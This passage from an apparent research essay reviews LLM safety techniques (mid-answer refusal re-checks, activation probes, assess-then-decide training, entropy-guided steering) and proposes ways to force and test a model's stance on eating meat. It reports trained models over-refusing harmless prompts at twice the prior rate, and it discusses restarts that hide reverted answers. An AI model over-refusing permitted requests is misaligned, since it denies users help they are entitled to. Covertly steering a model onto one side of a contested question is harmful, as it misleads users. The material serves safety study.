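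A list of fifty tokens can have this much effect because refusals reuse the same few words. No comparable list would protect the view that eating meat is wrong, because words such as "suffering", "health" and "tradition" appear in arguments on both sides.

### Checking an answer again partway through

Zhang and colleagues' own method repeats the safety check while the model is writing, without changing the model's weights. It uses the assistant header, the special tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. Safety training teaches a model to refuse right after these tokens, and the researchers found that inserting them in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse there too.

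The method has two versions. In the first, the program pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, copies the answer so far, inserts the header there and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the user receives it and the answer stops. Otherwise the program discards the copy and the original answer continues. In the second version, a linear probe uses the model's activations at the inserted header to classify the answer as harmful or harmless, so the model writes no extra tokens.

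In Gemma-2-9B, after 500 tokens of harmful text, the first version refused in 79 to 94 percent of cases and the second in at least 99.7 percent. The probe stayed close to 100 percent for texts of up to 2,500 tokens in all the open models tested. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, it still detected more than 99 percent of harmful answers at a depth of 100 tokens.

Each check by the probe takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, while a separate safety model needed nearly half a second for an answer of 10,000 tokens. On XSTest, whose safe prompts contain alarming words, the probe wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of Gemma's answers, while the first version wrongly stopped 6.2 percent. However, some harmful text can reach the user before a check stops the answer. The probe also needs access to the model's activations, which users of commercial services do not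 have.

These results bear on whether aligned models distinguish harmful from harmless text or have only learned to produce acceptable phrases. With the refusal gone, a probe still separated harmful from harmless answers with over 99.5 percent accuracy on held-out examples, and it also worked on test sets not used in its training. It should have found little difference if the models had learned only phrases. Its low error rate on XSTest suggests that it was not simply detecting alarming words. One DeepSeek model often failed to refuse after the header was inserted, even though the probe still detected the harm, so a model can represent the distinction without acting on it.

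That is far from moral understanding. The researchers trained the probe on labelled examples of harm, which developers largely agree on, and nobody could label answers about eating meat as right or wrong in the same way. A probe could at most learn which side an answer takes, or which side the model would usually take. If it could detect the model's usual side after a forced "Yes", it would show whether the forced word had changed the model's position or only its text.

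### Assessing a request before deciding

In *SHALLOWDEFEND* (October 2026), Ma, Liu and colleagues accept that a few early tokens settle the answer and try to make better use of them. They trained models to begin every turn by writing an assessment of what the user wants and whether it could cause harm, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. They designed the method for long conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges only gradually.

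The decision is a fixed label, so a simple program can check it. In one version, the model earns a reward of 1 if its label in the final turn is correct ("refuse" for a conversation known to be harmful, "comply" for one known to be harmless) and a reply follows. If no reply were required, the model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and nothing else. The other version uses a separate model to judge the reply and allows a third decision, to redirect the user to something safe.

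The table gives the average share of safe replies on five sets of harmful conversations and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models refused.

| Model | Safe replies, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe replies, Qwen3-8B | Over-refusal, Llama-3.1-8B | Over-refusal, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.9% | 46.1% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Three-part format, no training | 66.3% | 71.8% | 8.0% | 14.8% |
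| Trained, label checked | 90.4% | 93.4% | 20.4% | 26.4% |
| Trained, reply judged | 92.9% | 87.6% | 21.6% | 16.8% |

Training made both models much safer but at least doubled their over-refusal on this test, a greater loss of helpfulness than the "modest cost" in the paper's summary suggests. On a second set of harmless prompts, the trained Qwen models refused 43 to 57 percent, up from 16 percent before training. Scores on general benchmarks changed by less than a point.

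The decision mattered more than the assessment before it. When the researchers removed the decision line and trained the Llama model to assess and then reply, safety fell on every test set, and in conversations written by human testers it fell below the original model's. Removing the assessment instead reduced safety much less, but it increased over-refusal.

The researchers also overwrote the model's decision and let it continue, which makes this some of the closest evidence for what a forced verdict can do. Changing the label could make the reply safer or less safe, and a forced "refuse" led to a safe reply every time, even in the untrained model. However, the forced word came after an assessment rather than at the start of the answer, and it named an action rather than an opinion.

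Training also moved the point where the model changes most. When Ma and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models in the same format, the KL divergence between them was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. For a value question, the same order would let a model set out the considerations before its verdict, so they could influence its choice unless an operator then forced the verdict.

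### Steering the answer where the model is uncertain

Other researchers have intervened throughout the answer instead of at its start. In Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, a program measures the entropy of the next-token distribution at every step. It does nothing while the model is fairly certain. When the entropy H exceeds a threshold τ, it reweights the leading candidates:

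p′(v) ∝ p(v) · exp(β · V(v))

V(v) is a second model's estimate of the score a reward model will give the finished answer if token v comes next, and β sets how strongly that estimate influences the choice of token. The reward model has learned to rate answers for qualities such as helpfulness, so V doesn't measure moral values as such. At a temperature of 1, the rule is a logit bias that the second model recalculates at each uncertain point.

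The best results came from steering between 20 and 80 percent of the tokens. Steering more brought no improvement and sometimes lowered quality. Qwen3 base models, steered at 20 to 40 percent of tokens, matched or exceeded their instruction-tuned versions on most of the tests. The Llama 3 base models matched their instruction-tuned versions on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, which the researchers attributed to the base models' less fluent writing.

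Hu and colleagues also compared several rules for choosing where to intervene, including one that steered only the opening tokens. When they allowed few interventions, this rule did well on harmful requests, but its benefit soon levelled off, and it did worse on ordinary requests for help. Steering at uncertain points worked better on both. The opening seems to matter most when the main question is whether to answer. A two-paragraph argument about eating meat is more like an ordinary request, so the first token alone probably controls it less well than it controls a refusal.

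The method needs a second model at every steered token, though this model can be smaller than the one it guides. Steering about a fifth of the tokens usually matched the quality of generating eight answers and keeping the best, with roughly a quarter of the computation. The second model can pass on its own biases, and choosing tokens by uncertainty can miss important ones, because a token that the model writes with confidence may still change the course of an answer. Most of the scores come from an automatic reward model, although a check with GPT-4o showed similar trends.

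### What could be adapted to value stances

The middle column of the table is speculative because none of these methods was designed to keep an answer on one side of a moral question.

| Method | Possible use for a value stance | Main cost in the safety studies |
|---|---|---|
| Training to recover at later positions | Train on answers that meet an objection and return to the stance | Retraining, which later fine-tuning can undo |
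| Protecting 50 tokens | None obvious, because both sides share a vocabulary | 1 to 3 points of task accuracy |
| Renewed checks | Stop or restart an answer that has changed sides | A short delay, and access to activations for the probe |
| Assessment before the decision | Write the considerations, then a verdict, then the answer | At least twice as much over-refusal on XSTest |
| Steering at uncertain points | Favour tokens that tend to lead to the stance | A second model during generation |

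Steering at uncertain points would probably hold the stance best, because it can act again whenever the answer might change direction. It would also influence the reasoning most. Favouring the chosen side at each of these points will tend to remove concessions and serious objections, since an answer could change direction there. A renewed check interferes less, because it can leave objections in the answer and intervene only if the conclusion changes.

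Restarting answers that fail a check also changes what the operator can claim. If a forced "Yes" holds in 60 percent of answers and the program makes up to three attempts, about 94 percent of users will receive an answer that keeps the stance (1 − 0.4³). The restarts hide the answers that reverted, but they don't make the model more likely to keep the stance on any given attempt. A study that used such a check should report the rate before any restart.

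### Testing whether an imposed stance lasts

The safety results show why a single test is not enough. Models that refused reliably at the start of an answer failed later in the answer, and protection that looked strong disappeared after a little harmless fine-tuning. An imposed stance could be just as fragile, even if the first answer shows no sign of it.

A fair test compares adherence with and without the constraint under both the original and the changed conditions, because rewording a question can also shift the model's unconstrained answers. The share of the effect that survives is

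R = (F′ − B′) / (F − B)

where F is adherence with the forced token and B is the baseline, and the marks denote the changed condition. In an invented example, forcing "Yes" raises adherence from 0.20 to 0.70 on the original question and from 0.30 to 0.55 on a reworded one. R is then 0.25 / 0.50, so half the effect survives. Adherence of 0.55 alone would have made it look stronger.

To test whether the effect survives rewording, an experimenter could write ten versions of "Is eating meat wrong?", including some that describe a particular meal or farm, and for each one choose the token that expresses the target stance. The lowest R matters as much as the average because an operator cannot control how users phrase questions.

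Once the first token is no longer forced, the effect must vanish completely in a new conversation, because forcing a token doesn't change the model's weights. Any remaining difference would point to a fault, such as text carried over from the earlier conversation. In the same conversation, the forced answer stays in the text and can influence what the model writes next. To find out why, the experimenter could run a second group of conversations that present the same answer as a quotation from someone else. If the model's later answers shift equally in both groups, the argument itself is persuasive. If they shift more when the answer appears in the model's own turn, the model is also staying consistent with what it seems to have said.

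Follow-up questions could ask for a school lunch menu, a reply to a livestock farmer, or the strongest case for the other side followed by a verdict. The evidence is mixed on whether the forced position would persist. The assistant header brought back refusals in the middle of harmful answers, and it begins every new turn, so it might also bring back a model's usual moral position. But Armstrong found that a forced one-word answer still influenced the next answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually kept to an earlier answer that went against its preferences. A model's position on a disputed question may return less readily than its refusals, because safety training targets harmful requests much more directly than disputed questions.

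To test long conversations, the experimenter could place zero, five or twenty turns on unrelated subjects between the forced answer and the follow-up, and plot R against the number of turns. Another version would add a single sentence of the opposing case halfway through the forced answer, such as "Many people depend on meat for their living." If the rest of the answer acknowledges this sentence and returns to its position, the stance has held. If it drifts to the other side without explanation, the stance has been lost. If it ignores the sentence, the stance has held but the reasoning is worse, which the experimenter could not tell from R alone.
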